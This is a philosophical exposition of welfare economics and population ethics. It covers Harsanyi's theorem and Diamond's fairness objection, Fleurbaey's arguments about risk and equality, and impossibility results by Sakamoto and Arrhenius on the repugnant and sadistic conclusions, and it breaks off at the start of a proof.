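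If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being and all the weights are equal, the theorem leads to the prioritarian sum of square roots. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links our attitude to inequality between people with our attitude to risk within one life. Utilitarianism follows if a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives them a higher expectation of well-being. They admit that this condition seems implausible at first, because it makes an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing it all just as good as keeping what you have. In its favour, they suggest that if everyone must have the same attitude to risk, risk neutrality stands out as the symmetrical choice.

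Pareto for prospects, as stated here, assumes this neutrality. Replacing well-being with its square root still leaves all four prospects in the coin-toss case tied, because the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions has to reject Fair chances and Equal outcomes, just as a utilitarian does.

The theorem also requires people to agree on the probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob both have 5. Ann thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and Bob thinks it has an 80% chance of landing tails. They make a bet in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2. Each expects to gain 0.4, so by the third assumption the bet is an improvement. But the result will be (6, 3) or (3, 6), so the total falls from 10 to 9 either way. Ann and Bob both accept the bet only because they disagree about how the coin is likely to land. Mongin calls this kind of agreement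 "spurious unanimity". He and Pivato report that assumptions like Harsanyi's contradict each other if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's rule treats L1 and L3 as equally good, although L1 gives Bob a fair chance and L3 gives him none. Mark Machina later gave a similar example, in which a mother has one present and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to one of them, and Machina thinks this preference is rational.

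Diamond concluded that the overall ranking shouldn't have to fit expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato point out that his example requires giving up more than that, because it conflicts with Dominance, which many alternatives to expected utility theory retain. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) defends Dominance by imagining an adviser who shares our values and already knows how the coin will land. If one prospect has the better outcome on both heads and tails, we know the adviser would recommend it, so we may as well choose it.

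Fleurbaey uses climate change to show what can go wrong without Dominance. Suppose two regions would each have a well-being of 5 without climate change. With climate change, one would have 9.2 and the other 1, with each region equally likely to be the better off. Each region's expected well-being rises to 5.1, so climate change is an improvement under a rule that ranks prospects by the lowest individual expectation. Yet the same rule ranks (5, 5) above both possible outcomes, (9.2, 1) and (1, 9.2), so climate change is certain to produce an outcome that the rule ranks as worse.

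A similar choice comes up in safety policy. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people are far more willing to rescue someone in known danger than to prevent deaths among people they can't yet identify. Suppose a trapped miner has a 50% chance of dying, and 1,000 other miners each have a 0.1% chance. A rescue attempt would cut the trapped miner's risk to 30%, and safety equipment would halve the other miners' risk. The equipment would save 0.5 lives on average and the rescue only 0.2, but the rescue does more for the person with the worst prospects. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, sees this as mainly a dispute between judging how chances are shared before anyone knows the result (the ex ante approach) and judging the results (the ex post approach).

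### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi first replied that a moral ranking should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, including expected utility theory. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test whether those standards are right.

Harsanyi also argued that L3 already contains a fair chance, because Ann and Bob each might have been born in the other's place. Mongin and Pivato cite a response by Simon Grant and colleagues that a chance of being a different person need not count the same as a chance of getting something. Harsanyi's argument would also excuse a king who always gave the prize to his niece, since anyone might have been born as the niece.

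Another reply is that if a toss is always fairer than L3, the mother will never hand over the present. Once the coin has landed on heads, giving the present to the first child is like choosing L3, so she should toss again. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer that her decision can depend on the past, so one toss is enough. This is sensible, but it means that (1, 0) after a fair toss is better than (1, 0) without one, so the welfare profile leaves out something that matters.

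Fleurbaey (2006) argues that the coin toss adds no value in itself. Suppose a device selects the winner and shows the name. It makes no difference to an impartial observer whether the name is Ann's or Bob's, so hiding the name shouldn't make a difference either. A coin toss is much the same, because the conditions of the toss already determine the winner, even though we can't yet tell who it is. And even if the coin were truly random, we would still know in advance that exactly one person will win.

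Fleurbaey accepts that we would still prefer the toss if Ann won in L3 because she was the niece of the king's butler, but then we would be objecting to favouritism. If Ann won in L3 because of an earlier fair toss, it is much harder to see why L1 would be better. Someone who accepts this can give up Fair chances without approving of biased procedures, as long as the description of an outcome includes how it came about.

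### The case for equal outcomes

Fleurbaey credits the philosopher John Broome with the observation that L2 gives each person the same chance as L1 but leaves nobody behind the other. With Dominance and two further premises, we can turn this into an argument:

1. In L2, Ann and Bob always end up at the same level, so their situation is like that of one person taking a risk. Each expects 0.5, so L2 is as good as (0.5, 0.5) for certain.
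2. To anyone who cares at all about equality, (0.5, 0.5) is better than both (1, 0) and (0, 1).
3. A certain (0.5, 0.5) is therefore better than L1 however the coin lands. By a strict version of Dominance, it is better than L1, and so L2 is better too.

Pareto for prospects implies instead that L1 is as good as (0.5, 0.5), because both people have the same expectation in each. Fleurbaey replies that the two people are indifferent only because they don't know who will lose. Whoever is going to get 0 would choose (0.5, 0.5) if they knew. We already know there will be such a person, though not who it will be.

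This weakens the case for Pareto, but utilitarians have an answer. The person who will get 1 would choose L1 if they knew this, so the informed preferences conflict. Fleurbaey settles the conflict by giving priority to the worse-off person, which a utilitarian has no reason to accept.

Some people would rank L1 above L2 for a different reason. Suppose 1 means living and 0 means dying, so that L1 involves exactly one death and L2 has an even chance of none or two. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney noted in 1980 that many people would accept one certain death to avoid the risk of a larger disaster. He also noted that people want to share risks equally, and showed that an ex post rule can't satisfy both wishes if it gives each number of deaths a value and takes the average.

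To see why, suppose Ann's and Bob's fates depend on separate coins. The chances of zero, one and two deaths are 25%, 50% and 25%. Compared with letting Bob die for certain, this moves 25 percentage points from one death to none and another 25 from one death to two. Going from separate coins to L2's shared coin makes the same change again. If the first change is an improvement because it shares the risk, the second must be an improvement too, so the rule ranks the prospect with the greatest risk of disaster highest. Fleurbaey suspects that the wish to avoid disasters comes from concern for later generations, who can't be affected here because the example includes everyone.

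### What equal outcomes costs

Equal outcomes implies that one prospect can be worse than another even though it gives everyone higher expected well-being. In Mongin and Pivato's example, a coin toss decides who gets the higher level of well-being.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Each person's expectation | Sum of square roots, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 | 12 |
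| Narrow gap | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 | 13 |

The expected sum of square roots and the expected level of the worst-off person are both higher with the narrow gap. But Ann and Bob would each choose the wide gap if they considered only their own expected well-being.

The sum of square roots can also rank an option higher when it gives everyone lower expected well-being, even if there is no inequality to prevent. If Ann and Bob share an even chance of both having 16 or both having 0, each expects 8. The expected sum of square roots is 4, whereas (5, 5) for certain scores about 4.47, so the rule ranks the certain 5 higher.

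Fleurbaey (2009) avoids this by replacing each outcome with its equal level, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expectation of that level. Under the square-root rule, the equal level for (16, 16) is 16, so the gamble now scores 8 and ranks above the certain 5. The expected level of the worst-off person already has this form, because under maximin the equal level is the worst-off person's level.

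But rules of this kind violate separability if they give any weight to equality. Take the rule that ranks options by the expected level of the worst-off person. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or take an even chance of 4.2 or 0, and Bob's level is the same either way. If Bob has 10, Ann is always the worst off, so the gamble scores 2.1 against 2 and she should take it. If Bob has 2, the worst-off person has 2 if Ann wins and 0 if she loses, so the gamble scores only 1 and she should refuse it. Bob could be someone who died centuries ago, and Ann's choice would still depend on how well off he was. We could leave the dead out, but then our ranking would change as people died.

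Fleurbaey proves that no rule can avoid this problem while keeping Dominance and giving any weight to equality. Consider three prospects:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann's gamble | (4.1, 2) | (0.1, 2) |
| Shared gamble | (2.9, 2.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |

Suppose we accept Pareto only when everyone who takes a risk shares the same fate and nobody else is affected. Ann's gamble is then better than Safe, because she expects 2.1 instead of 2. Safe is better than the shared gamble, from which both people expect 1.9. So Ann's gamble is better than the shared one. But someone who cares enough about equality will rank (2.9, 2.9) above (4.1, 2), and (0.9, 0.9) above (0.1, 2). By Dominance, the shared gamble is then at least as good as Ann's, which is a contradiction. Someone who cares less about equality faces the same contradiction if we move 4.1, 0.1, 2.9 and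 0.9 closer to 4, 0, 3 and 1.

This is a more serious problem for egalitarians than the original clash. Fleurbaey's argument about ignorance doesn't apply to Ann's gamble, because nobody knows in advance whether it will turn out well. Egalitarians who keep Dominance must therefore accept that whether Ann's gamble is worth taking depends on the well-being of someone it doesn't affect.

### Keeping both kinds of equality

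Many people would rank L2 above L1 and L1 above L3. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that neither the ex ante nor the ex post approach alone can produce this ranking. In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler argue that we have to consider inequality and uncertainty together. The fourth witness does this by adding an ex ante score to an ex post one.

Fleurbaey objects that such a rule combines the drawbacks of both approaches. Under the fourth witness, (3, 3) for certain scores 6. A toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores only 5, so it ranks lower, although each person expects 5 from it instead of 3. If we raise the loser's level from 0 to 1, the toss scores 6.5 and ranks above (3, 3). Yet (10, 1) and (1, 10) each score only 2 when certain, so the rule now ranks the toss above (3, 3) even though it ranks both possible results below (3, 3). Different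 weights would change these numbers, but no weights would let the rule satisfy either Pareto or Dominance while it also satisfies Fair chances and Equal outcomes.

Broome has proposed keeping Pareto and Dominance by counting unfairness as a loss of well-being. Suppose that ending up worse off than someone else lowers a person's well-being by 0.1 after a fair toss and by 0.2 without one. L1 gives (1, −0.1) or (−0.1, 1), with a total of 0.9 either way. L3 gives (1, −0.2), with a total of 0.8. L2 still has an expected total of 1, so expected total well-being ranks L2 above L1 and L1 above L3. This ranking violates neither Pareto nor Dominance, because L1 and L2 no longer give people the same expectations, and L3's outcome is no longer one of L1's.

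Like Hammond's broad measure of welfare, this proposal requires us to decide first how bad unfairness is, and the axioms don't help us choose between 0.1 and 0.01. Fleurbaey accepts that having had a fair chance can be part of how well someone's life goes, since it is a fact about that person. He is less satisfied with treating inequality this way, because we still have to work out how to include it, and some simple methods lead back to an ordinary ex post rule. The proposal therefore works better for fair chances than for equal outcomes, where egalitarians still have to choose between Pareto and their concern for equality.

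## Worked case: populations of different sizes

Climate policy, family planning and public health affect how many people will ever live, as well as how well their lives go. To judge such choices, we have to compare welfare profiles of different lengths. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, points out that a theory for a fixed population doesn't tell us how. Rankings by total and by average well-being always agree when the number of people is the same, but can disagree when it isn't.

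Blackorby and colleagues measure lifetime well-being on a scale where a life at 0 is neutral, meaning it is as good for the person as a life without any experiences. Lives above 0 are worth living, and lives below 0 are not.

### Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding, so an extra person improves the outcome only if her well-being is above that level. The table uses a critical level of 2.

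| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 101 people at 1 | 101 | 1 | −101 |
| Ten people at 10 and one at −1 | 99 | 9 | 77 |
| Ten people at 10 and 100 at 1 | 200 | 1.8 | −20 |

Total utilitarianism ranks 101 people at welfare level 1 above ten people at welfare level 10. It leads to the repugnant conclusion that, however good the lives in a population are, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better, because its total welfare is higher.

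Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, because an average of 1 is worse than an average of 10 however many people there are. But suppose we must add either one person at −1 or 100 people at 1 to the original ten people at 10. Average utilitarianism favours adding the person at −1, since the average is then 9 instead of 1.8. This illustrates the sadistic conclusion, that adding people whose lives are not worth living can be better than adding people whose lives are. Average utilitarianism can even count adding a bad life as an improvement. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, two people have 6 and −14, and adding a third at −2 raises the average from −4 to about −3.3.

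Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion if the critical level is positive. With a critical level of 2, each person at 1 lowers the score by 1, so adding more of them makes the outcome worse. But the rule leads to the sadistic conclusion, because adding 100 people at 1 lowers the score by 100, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by only 3.

Variable-value rules, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in the 1980s, are a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. They multiply average well-being by a number that grows with the population but never passes a ceiling, so they resemble total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove that these rules lead to the sadistic conclusion. They also prove that, in a much wider class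 of rules, every rule that avoids the repugnant conclusion leads to the sadistic one. Their proof assumes a limit property, under which the well-being levels of any small group stop mattering once enough other people share a single level.

### Sakamoto's six axioms

Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, studies which axioms are compatible with avoiding both conclusions for rules in general, not just particular families. His first theorem is that no rule satisfies all six axioms below, some of which have shorter names here than in his paper.

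- **No repugnance:** for at least one population of people above 0 and at least one positive level, no number of people at that level is better than that population.
- **No sadism:** adding people above 0 to a population is always at least as good as adding people below 0, however many there are of each.
- **Minimal Equity:** sharing a population's total well-being equally never makes the outcome worse.
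- **Minimal Increasing:** if everyone in a population has the same level, raising them all to the same higher level is an improvement.
- **Extended Continuity:** the continuity axiom also holds when we compare populations of different sizes.
- **Compensation:** if everyone in a population is above 0, large enough gains for them can make up for adding one person at 0.

An example that starts with ten people at welfare level 10 shows why the axioms clash. Compensation implies that some gain for these ten would make up for adding a person at 0. Suppose raising all ten to 20 is enough.

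1. Ten people at 20 and one at 0 are then at least as good as ten people at 10.
2. By No sadism, adding one person at any positive level, such as 0.1 or 0.01, is at least as good as adding 390 people at any negative level. As these levels approach 0, Extended Continuity implies that adding one person at 0 is at least as good as adding 390 at 0. The same argument with the numbers swapped gives the reverse, so the two additions are equally good.
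3. Ten people at 20 and 390 at 0 are therefore also at least as good as ten people at 10. They have a total of 200, so by Minimal Equity 400 people at 0.5 are at least as good again.
4. By Minimal Increasing, 400 people at 1 are better still, and so they are better than ten people at 10.

The argument works for any starting population and any positive level in place of 1. However large the gains in the first step have to be, adding enough people at 0 brings the average as close to 0 as we like. This contradicts No repugnance. Sakamoto notes that the proof doesn't require a complete ranking, so leaving some populations unranked doesn't avoid the contradiction.

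The second step has the odd implication that even if adding one person at 0 to a flourishing population is very bad, then adding a million more at 0 makes no difference. An egalitarian might reject the step for this reason alone.

### A witness for each axiom dropped

The six axioms form a minimal conflict, because there is a witness for each set of five.

| Axiom dropped | Witness for the other five |
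|---|---|
| No repugnance | Total utilitarianism |
| No sadism | Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level |
| Minimal Equity | Ranking populations by their best-off person |
| Minimal Increasing | Universal indifference |
| Compensation | Sakamoto's rule: a capped total plus a geometric mean |
| Extended Continuity | Least total suffering first, then the highest average |

There are therefore six maximal compatible sets, each leaving out one axiom. We can set aside the set without Minimal Increasing, because under any rule that satisfies the remaining axioms, some equal gain for everybody doesn't count as an improvement.

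The set without Minimal Equity contains geometrism, a less crude rule than looking only at the best-off person. Theodore Sider described it in 1991. Geometrism ranks the people above 0 from best off to worst off and gives each a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. It treats people below 0 separately, starting with the worst off. If the fraction is one half, any number of people at 1 score less than 2 in total, so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. But Greaves objects that the rule favours inequality. It scores (100, 20) at 110 and (65, 65) at 97.5, although the second profile is equal and has the higher total. Sider offered the rule only as a counterexample to a claim about what variable-value theories must imply, and didn't recommend it.

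### A utopia that one person can ruin

Sakamoto shows that the axioms other than Compensation are consistent by constructing a rule that adds two numbers. The first rises with total well-being but never passes a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of the n people's well-being levels, which is the nth root of their product, or 0 if anyone's level is 0 or below.

Suppose a population's score is T/(1 + |T|) plus the geometric mean of its welfare levels, where T is total welfare and the geometric mean is set to 0 if anyone is below 0. The first term is always less than 1, so any number of people at 1 score less than 2, while ten people at 10 score about 11. The rule therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding someone below 0 lowers the total and makes the geometric mean 0. The rule satisfies Anonymity, Strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton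 as well.

A trillion people at 100 score almost 101. If we add one person at 0, the geometric mean becomes 0 and the score drops below 1. A world containing a single person at 1 scores 1.5, so it ranks above this larger world, and no gain to the trillion could change that. Sakamoto gives a similar example of a "galactic utopia" and concludes that the rule is unacceptable. Extended Continuity doesn't make the rule gradual in any useful sense. If the extra person had 0.001 instead of 0, the score would fall by only about a billionth of a point.

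The rule also avoids the repugnant conclusion only when everyone's welfare is above 0. If one person is at −1 in both outcomes, both geometric means are 0 and the rule compares totals instead, so it ranks 101 people at 1 above ten people at 10. At least one person in history has surely had a life at or below 0, so in practice the rule would give the same rankings as total utilitarianism.

Cato and Harada (2023) show in *A simple impossibility theorem in population ethics* that this problem is widespread. They prove that any rule satisfying Minimal Increasing and a version of the limit property leads either to the sadistic conclusion or to a repugnant conclusion about additions. The latter says that, for some background population, adding enough people with lives barely above 0 is better than adding any given group with excellent lives. Their proof does not use Minimal Equity or continuity.

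Bossert and colleagues give a simpler example of a ranking that satisfies the remaining axioms once Compensation is dropped, and they use it to show the limits of their theorem. It places every one-person population above every larger one and makes all other comparisons by total well-being. One person at well-being 10 therefore ranks above any number of people at 1, as No repugnance requires. But one person at −100 also ranks above a billion people at 100, which shows that No repugnance is a weak requirement.

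### Repairing the witness for continuity

For the set without Extended Continuity, Sakamoto's third theorem uses a rule that first minimises total suffering, meaning the total amount by which people fall below 0. It breaks ties by multiplying the average well-being of the people above 0 by an increasing function f of their number. The rule violates Strong Pareto, although Sakamoto states that it satisfies it.

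Let f(n) be 1 − 2^(−n), which is 0.5 for one person and 0.75 for two. The profile (10, 0) has one person above 0, so it scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. In (10, 1) the average is 5.5, so the score is 5.5 × 0.75 = 4.125. Raising the second person from 0 to 1 therefore makes the outcome worse under this rule. The rule also violates Minimal Equity, because (5, 5) scores only 3.75.

A person at 0 doesn't count towards the average, but the same person at 1 does and pulls it down. Every choice of f with a ceiling has this problem for some population. If f has no ceiling, the theory again implies the repugnant conclusion.

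We can repair the theorem by breaking ties with the average over everyone, including people at or below 0. The new rule passes each test:

- Adding people below 0 increases suffering and adding people above 0 doesn't, so it satisfies No sadism.
- When nobody suffers, the average decides, so ten people at 10 beat any number at 1 and No repugnance holds.
- A gain for one person that costs nobody anything either reduces suffering or leaves it unchanged and raises the average. This gives Strong Pareto, and with it Minimal Increasing.
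- A Pigou-Dalton transfer never increases total suffering and leaves the average unchanged. Repeated transfers lead to equality, so Minimal Equity holds as well.
- Adding a person at 0 to a population above 0 causes no suffering, and the others can gain enough to restore the average, as Compensation requires.

The rule isn't continuous, because it ranks (100, −0.001) below (1, 1) but (100, 0) above it.

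### The price of avoiding both conclusions

Both of these example rules let one bad life outweigh any amount of happiness. Every other rule that satisfies either set of axioms does the same, because this follows from the four axioms the sets share: No repugnance, No sadism, Minimal Equity and Minimal Increasing.

Suppose that no number of people at 1 is better than ten people at 10. Now consider a trillion people at 1,000 and one person at −0.001. No sadism implies that replacing the one person below 0 with any number of people at 0.1 would be at least as good. If we add two quadrillion of them, the average over everybody is about 0.6. Minimal Equity and Minimal Increasing then imply that a population of the same size with everyone at 1 would be better still. By assumption, ten people at 10 are at least as good as that population, so they are better than a trillion people at 1,000 and one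 person at −0.001.

Other rules may have a different population in place of the ten people at 10, but each ranks some population above every group of two or more in which anyone is even slightly below 0. Giving up Compensation or Extended Continuity therefore has an extreme result, though it looks like a technical concession. Most people would do better to give up No repugnance, No sadism or Minimal Equity.

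### From a bar on sadism to independence

Sakamoto goes on to strengthen the two bars. Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, but with a critical level of 2, enough people at 3 are still better than any population, however well off. This is a case of the weak repugnant conclusion: there is some positive level such that, for any population, enough people at that level are better. A rule avoids it if, for every level, there is some population that no number of people at that level can beat. (The formula in the paper omits the negation and so states the conclusion itself, but the proofs use the intended axiom.)

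His stronger ban on sadism applies to any two groups, not only to one above 0 and one below. If group A is at least as good as group B, adding A to any population must be at least as good as adding B, and if A is better, adding A must be better. He proves that this is equivalent to an axiom Blackorby and colleagues call existence independence, under which adding the same people to two populations never changes how those populations compare.

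The word "stronger" is misleading, because a rule can satisfy the new condition and violate the old one. With a critical level of 2, one person at −1 scores −3 and 100 people at 1 score −100, so critical-level utilitarianism ranks the 100 people as the worse group on their own. Ranking their addition as worse therefore satisfies independence, but it is also the sadistic conclusion.

Sakamoto's fourth theorem is that independence conflicts with avoiding the weak repugnant conclusion, given Minimal Equity, Minimal Increasing and one further axiom. This axiom requires at least one population to have a critical level, which is a welfare level at which adding a person makes the population neither better nor worse. Suppose this level is 2.

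1. By independence, adding a person at 2 makes no difference to any other population either.
2. Ten people at 10 are therefore as good as ten people at 10 and 90 people at 2.
3. This larger population has a total of 280, so by Minimal Equity 100 people at 2.8 are at least as good.
4. By Minimal Increasing, 100 people at 3 are better, and so they are better than ten people at 10.

With more people at 2, the same argument works for any starting population. The critical level determines how bad the result is. If the critical level is 50, enough people at 51 are better than any population, which few would find repugnant. But Sakamoto proves that a high critical level has its own problem. All populations with everyone at 50 are then equally good, regardless of size, so one person at 50 is better than a billion people at 49. Greaves describes the same dilemma, in which a low critical level leads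 to something close to the repugnant conclusion, while a high one makes the sadistic conclusion worse because it counts more lives worth living as bad additions.

### Why a weaker bar doesn't help

Sakamoto's fifth theorem shows that we can avoid this result by weakening the ban on sadism. The weaker version requires only that if group A is better than group B, adding A is at least as good as adding B. He proves this with a rule that extends leximin to populations of different sizes by lengthening the shorter list of welfare levels with copies of its highest level.

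This witness fails because adding the same person to two populations can reverse their ranking. To compare (2, 3) with (2), we lengthen the second profile to (2, 2), so (2, 3) is better. If we add a person at level 10 to both, we have to compare (2, 3, 10) with (2, 10). We lengthen the second profile to (2, 10, 10), which is better than (2, 3, 10).

No other witness can replace this one, because the axioms in the theorem, including Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton, contradict each other. Suppose 2 is a critical level for some population W, and let V be any other population.

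1. By Strong Pareto, adding a person at 2.5 improves W. By the weaker bar, V and W together with that person are at least as good as V and W alone.
2. By Strong Pareto, adding a person at 3 to V and W is strictly better than adding nobody.
3. If adding a person at 3 made V worse, the weaker bar would make V and W without that person at least as good as with them, which contradicts the previous step. So adding a person at 3 never makes any population worse.
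4. If V is ten people at 10, we can add 90 people at 3 and share the total of 370 equally. Each of the 100 people has 3.7, so 100 people at 4 are better than V.

With enough people at 3, this works for every V, which is the weak repugnant conclusion. The sixth theorem adds Extended Continuity to nearly the same axioms and proves that they clash. The argument above shows that the clash doesn't depend on continuity, so accepting sudden jumps wouldn't avoid it. Replacing Strong Pareto with Weak Pareto removes the clash, because maximin satisfies Weak Pareto and all the other axioms, but maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off person.

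The seventh theorem drops the requirement that some population have a critical level. Its example is an ordering that always ranks the smaller population higher and uses well-being only to compare populations of the same size. This ordering satisfies even the stronger condition against sadism, as well as Extended Continuity, Strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton. But it also implies that losing people is always an improvement, no matter how good their lives are, and Sakamoto regards it as absolutely unacceptable.

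He concludes that two classes of rules are worth considering. Critical-level rules satisfy independence but imply the weak repugnant conclusion. Rank-dependent rules avoid that conclusion but violate independence, because a person's weight depends on how many others are worse off.

The geometric Gini rule, for example, gives the worst-off person a weight of 1 and everyone else half the weight of the next worse-off person. Any number of people at 1 then score less than 2, while ten people at 10 score almost 20. For any positive level, a large enough population at a slightly higher level is better than any number of people at the original one. But the ranking of two outcomes can depend on people who are unaffected. Two people at 3 score 4.5, which is better than one person at 4, but if both outcomes also include someone at 20, the scores become 9.5 and 14, and the outcome with the person at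 4 is better. The rule also leads to the original sadistic conclusion. If one person already exists at 20, adding someone at −1 gives a score of 9, which is better than the 4.25 from adding three people at 1.

### The case for a positive critical level

Blackorby and colleagues choose critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level, mainly to keep independence. They adapt an example of Parfit's in which a parent has a disabled child. The parent can either spend resources on the child, which gives the parent a well-being of 6 and the child 5, or have a second child, who will have 6, while the first remains at 0. Euclid, who died long ago, has the same well-being either way.

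Under average utilitarianism, the better choice depends on Euclid's well-being. If it was 4, helping the first child is better, with an average of 5 instead of 4. If it was −10, having the second child is better, with an average of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Under total utilitarianism, Euclid doesn't affect the ranking, but having the second child is better by 12 to 11, which many people find wrong. With a critical level of 2, helping the first child is better by 7 to 6, regardless of Euclid's well-being or whether he existed.

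Like separability, independence has the practical advantage that we can rank policies without finding out how well off unaffected people are, or even how many there are. If we add independence to Strong Pareto, Anonymity, continuity and the existence of critical levels, the only rules left are critical-level rules, including versions that give priority to the worse off.

To show what avoiding both conclusions would involve, Blackorby and colleagues also construct a restricted critical-level rule, which sorts populations into three classes. The top class contains populations whose average is above the critical level, ranked by their critical-level scores. The second contains those with a lower but positive average, ranked by that average, and the third contains the rest, ranked by their totals. This rule violates independence, and it avoids the sadistic conclusion only because they define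 that conclusion differently, as the claim that every population in which everyone is below 0 is better than some larger population in which everyone is above 0. The rule still leads to the sadistic conclusion as defined earlier, which concerns additions to an existing population. With a critical level of 2, adding one person at −1 to ten people at 10 leaves the average at 9, in the top class, but adding 100 people at 1 instead lowers it to 1.8, in the second class.

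The difference matters for their defence of critical-level utilitarianism, which leads to the sadistic conclusion on both definitions. They argue that this rarely matters in practice. If some available option has an average above the critical level, the best option will too, so the rule won't choose a population in which everyone is below 0. That is correct, but the rule can still choose to add the person at −1. If the only options are to add that person or the 100 people at 1, the rule adds the person at −1, and the average in that option is above the critical level.

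They also argue that the rule ranks a large population at 1 below a small one at −1 only because it already treats adding a life at 1 as bad. This explains the verdict, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that adding a life worth living can't in itself make the world worse. The better argument for their view is that the alternatives make our choices depend on the lives of people long dead, such as Euclid.

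### Deriving the critical level

The defence leaves open where the critical level should be. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, derive it from a planner's own ranking instead of fixing it in advance. They describe a population by how many people occupy each position, where a position can be an income, a state of health or a whole life. Besides completeness and transitivity, they need only two axioms. Their Union axiom restates the independence axiom. Under their Archimedean axiom, if population K is better than population L, adding enough copies of K to one outcome and as many copies of L to another makes the first outcome better, whatever else differs between them.

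These axioms hold exactly when the planner gives each position a number and ranks populations by the sum. A position's number is 0 if the planner is indifferent to adding people there. If the planner is indifferent to adding lives at 2, the critical level is 2. The Archimedean axiom also excludes the rule that always favours smaller populations. Under that rule, one extra person makes an outcome worse however many others are better off. But with the axiom, the weak repugnant conclusion follows again, because enough people in any position with a positive number are better than any given population.

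Rusonik and Gilboa see the Archimedean axiom as the main test of whether utilitarian reasoning suits a problem. If a life is better than a death, and a monthly income of $1,100 is better than one of $1,000, the axiom implies that enough such pay rises outweigh a death. In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) therefore apply the axiom only to positions that the planner is willing to trade off against each other. They also add a monotonicity axiom, under which no population is worse than having nobody. The resulting rules sort positions into tiers and add up the numbers within each tier. A lower tier matters only when the populations being compared have equal sums in every higher tier. For example, if food were in the top tier and opera in a lower one, no amount of opera could justify hunger.

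Suppose we put lives at 5 or above in the top tier and all others in a lower tier. No number of people at 1 can then outweigh a single person at 10, so the ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion, and it still satisfies independence. But it violates Minimal Equity, because (8, 0) has someone in the top tier and so ranks above (4, 4). One person's fall from 5 to 4.9 also outweighs raising any number of others from 0 to 4.

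Another drawback of the monotonicity axiom is that it prevents the rule from counting any life as bad, even one of unrelieved misery. Rusonik and colleagues adopt it because they don't want a planner to decide that some lives aren't worth living. They say a version of their result holds without the axiom. In that version, positions can have negative numbers, and the critical level is again wherever the planner's number is 0.

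## Looking for unstated assumptions behind a clash

A proof that axioms clash often relies on assumptions it doesn't list. It may depend on how finely levels of well-being are divided, on the ranking being complete or transitive, or on every outcome being certain. If one of these assumptions is false, the listed axioms may be compatible. To test this, we find the steps that use the assumption, drop the assumption, and look for a rule that satisfies the original axioms.

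Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems about populations of different sizes, and other philosophers have examined them closely for unstated assumptions. He presents the sixth, his favourite, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011).

### The five conditions of the sixth theorem

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so a theorem that assumes we must avoid it doesn't challenge their view. Arrhenius therefore starts from the very repugnant conclusion, which is harder to accept. It says that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent one. Total utilitarianism implies both conclusions, but someone who gives extra weight to suffering could accept the repugnant conclusion and reject the very repugnant one.

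The theorem assumes that well-being comes in levels, with only a slight difference between adjacent levels. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas compares one step up to the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate. A realistic scale would need very many steps, but whole numbers from −100 to just over 100 are enough to show how the proof works. Lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living, lives at 100 or above are excellent, and lives at −100 are terrible. In the table, n[w] means n people at level w, and P is a population of unaffected people.

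| Condition | In plain words | Exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | An equal population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off | n[w] is better than any n people who are all below w |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Lifting enough people from barely good to excellent lives makes up for one person's slight loss | For each w there is an n such that, for every P, every b from 1 to 3 and every c of at least 100, P + 1[w] + n[c] is at least as good as P + 1[w+1] + n[b] |
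| Non-Elitism | A better-off person's slight loss is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level | For any x and z with x − 1 above z, there is an n such that, for every P with levels from z to x, P + (n+1)[x−1] is at least as good as P + 1[x] + n[z] |
| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of bad lives, adding lives worth living is always at least as good as adding them | There is a negative w and an n such that, for every P, adding any number of people at any positive level is at least as good as adding n[w] |
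| Weak Quality Addition | For some number of terrible lives, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones | There is a negative w and an m such that, for every P, there is an n and a c of at least 100 for which P + n[c] is at least as good as P + m[w] + k[b], for every k and every b from 1 to 3 |

### The proof in Thomas's version

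Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority each concern a slight loss. The proof begins by repeating them until the losses are large.

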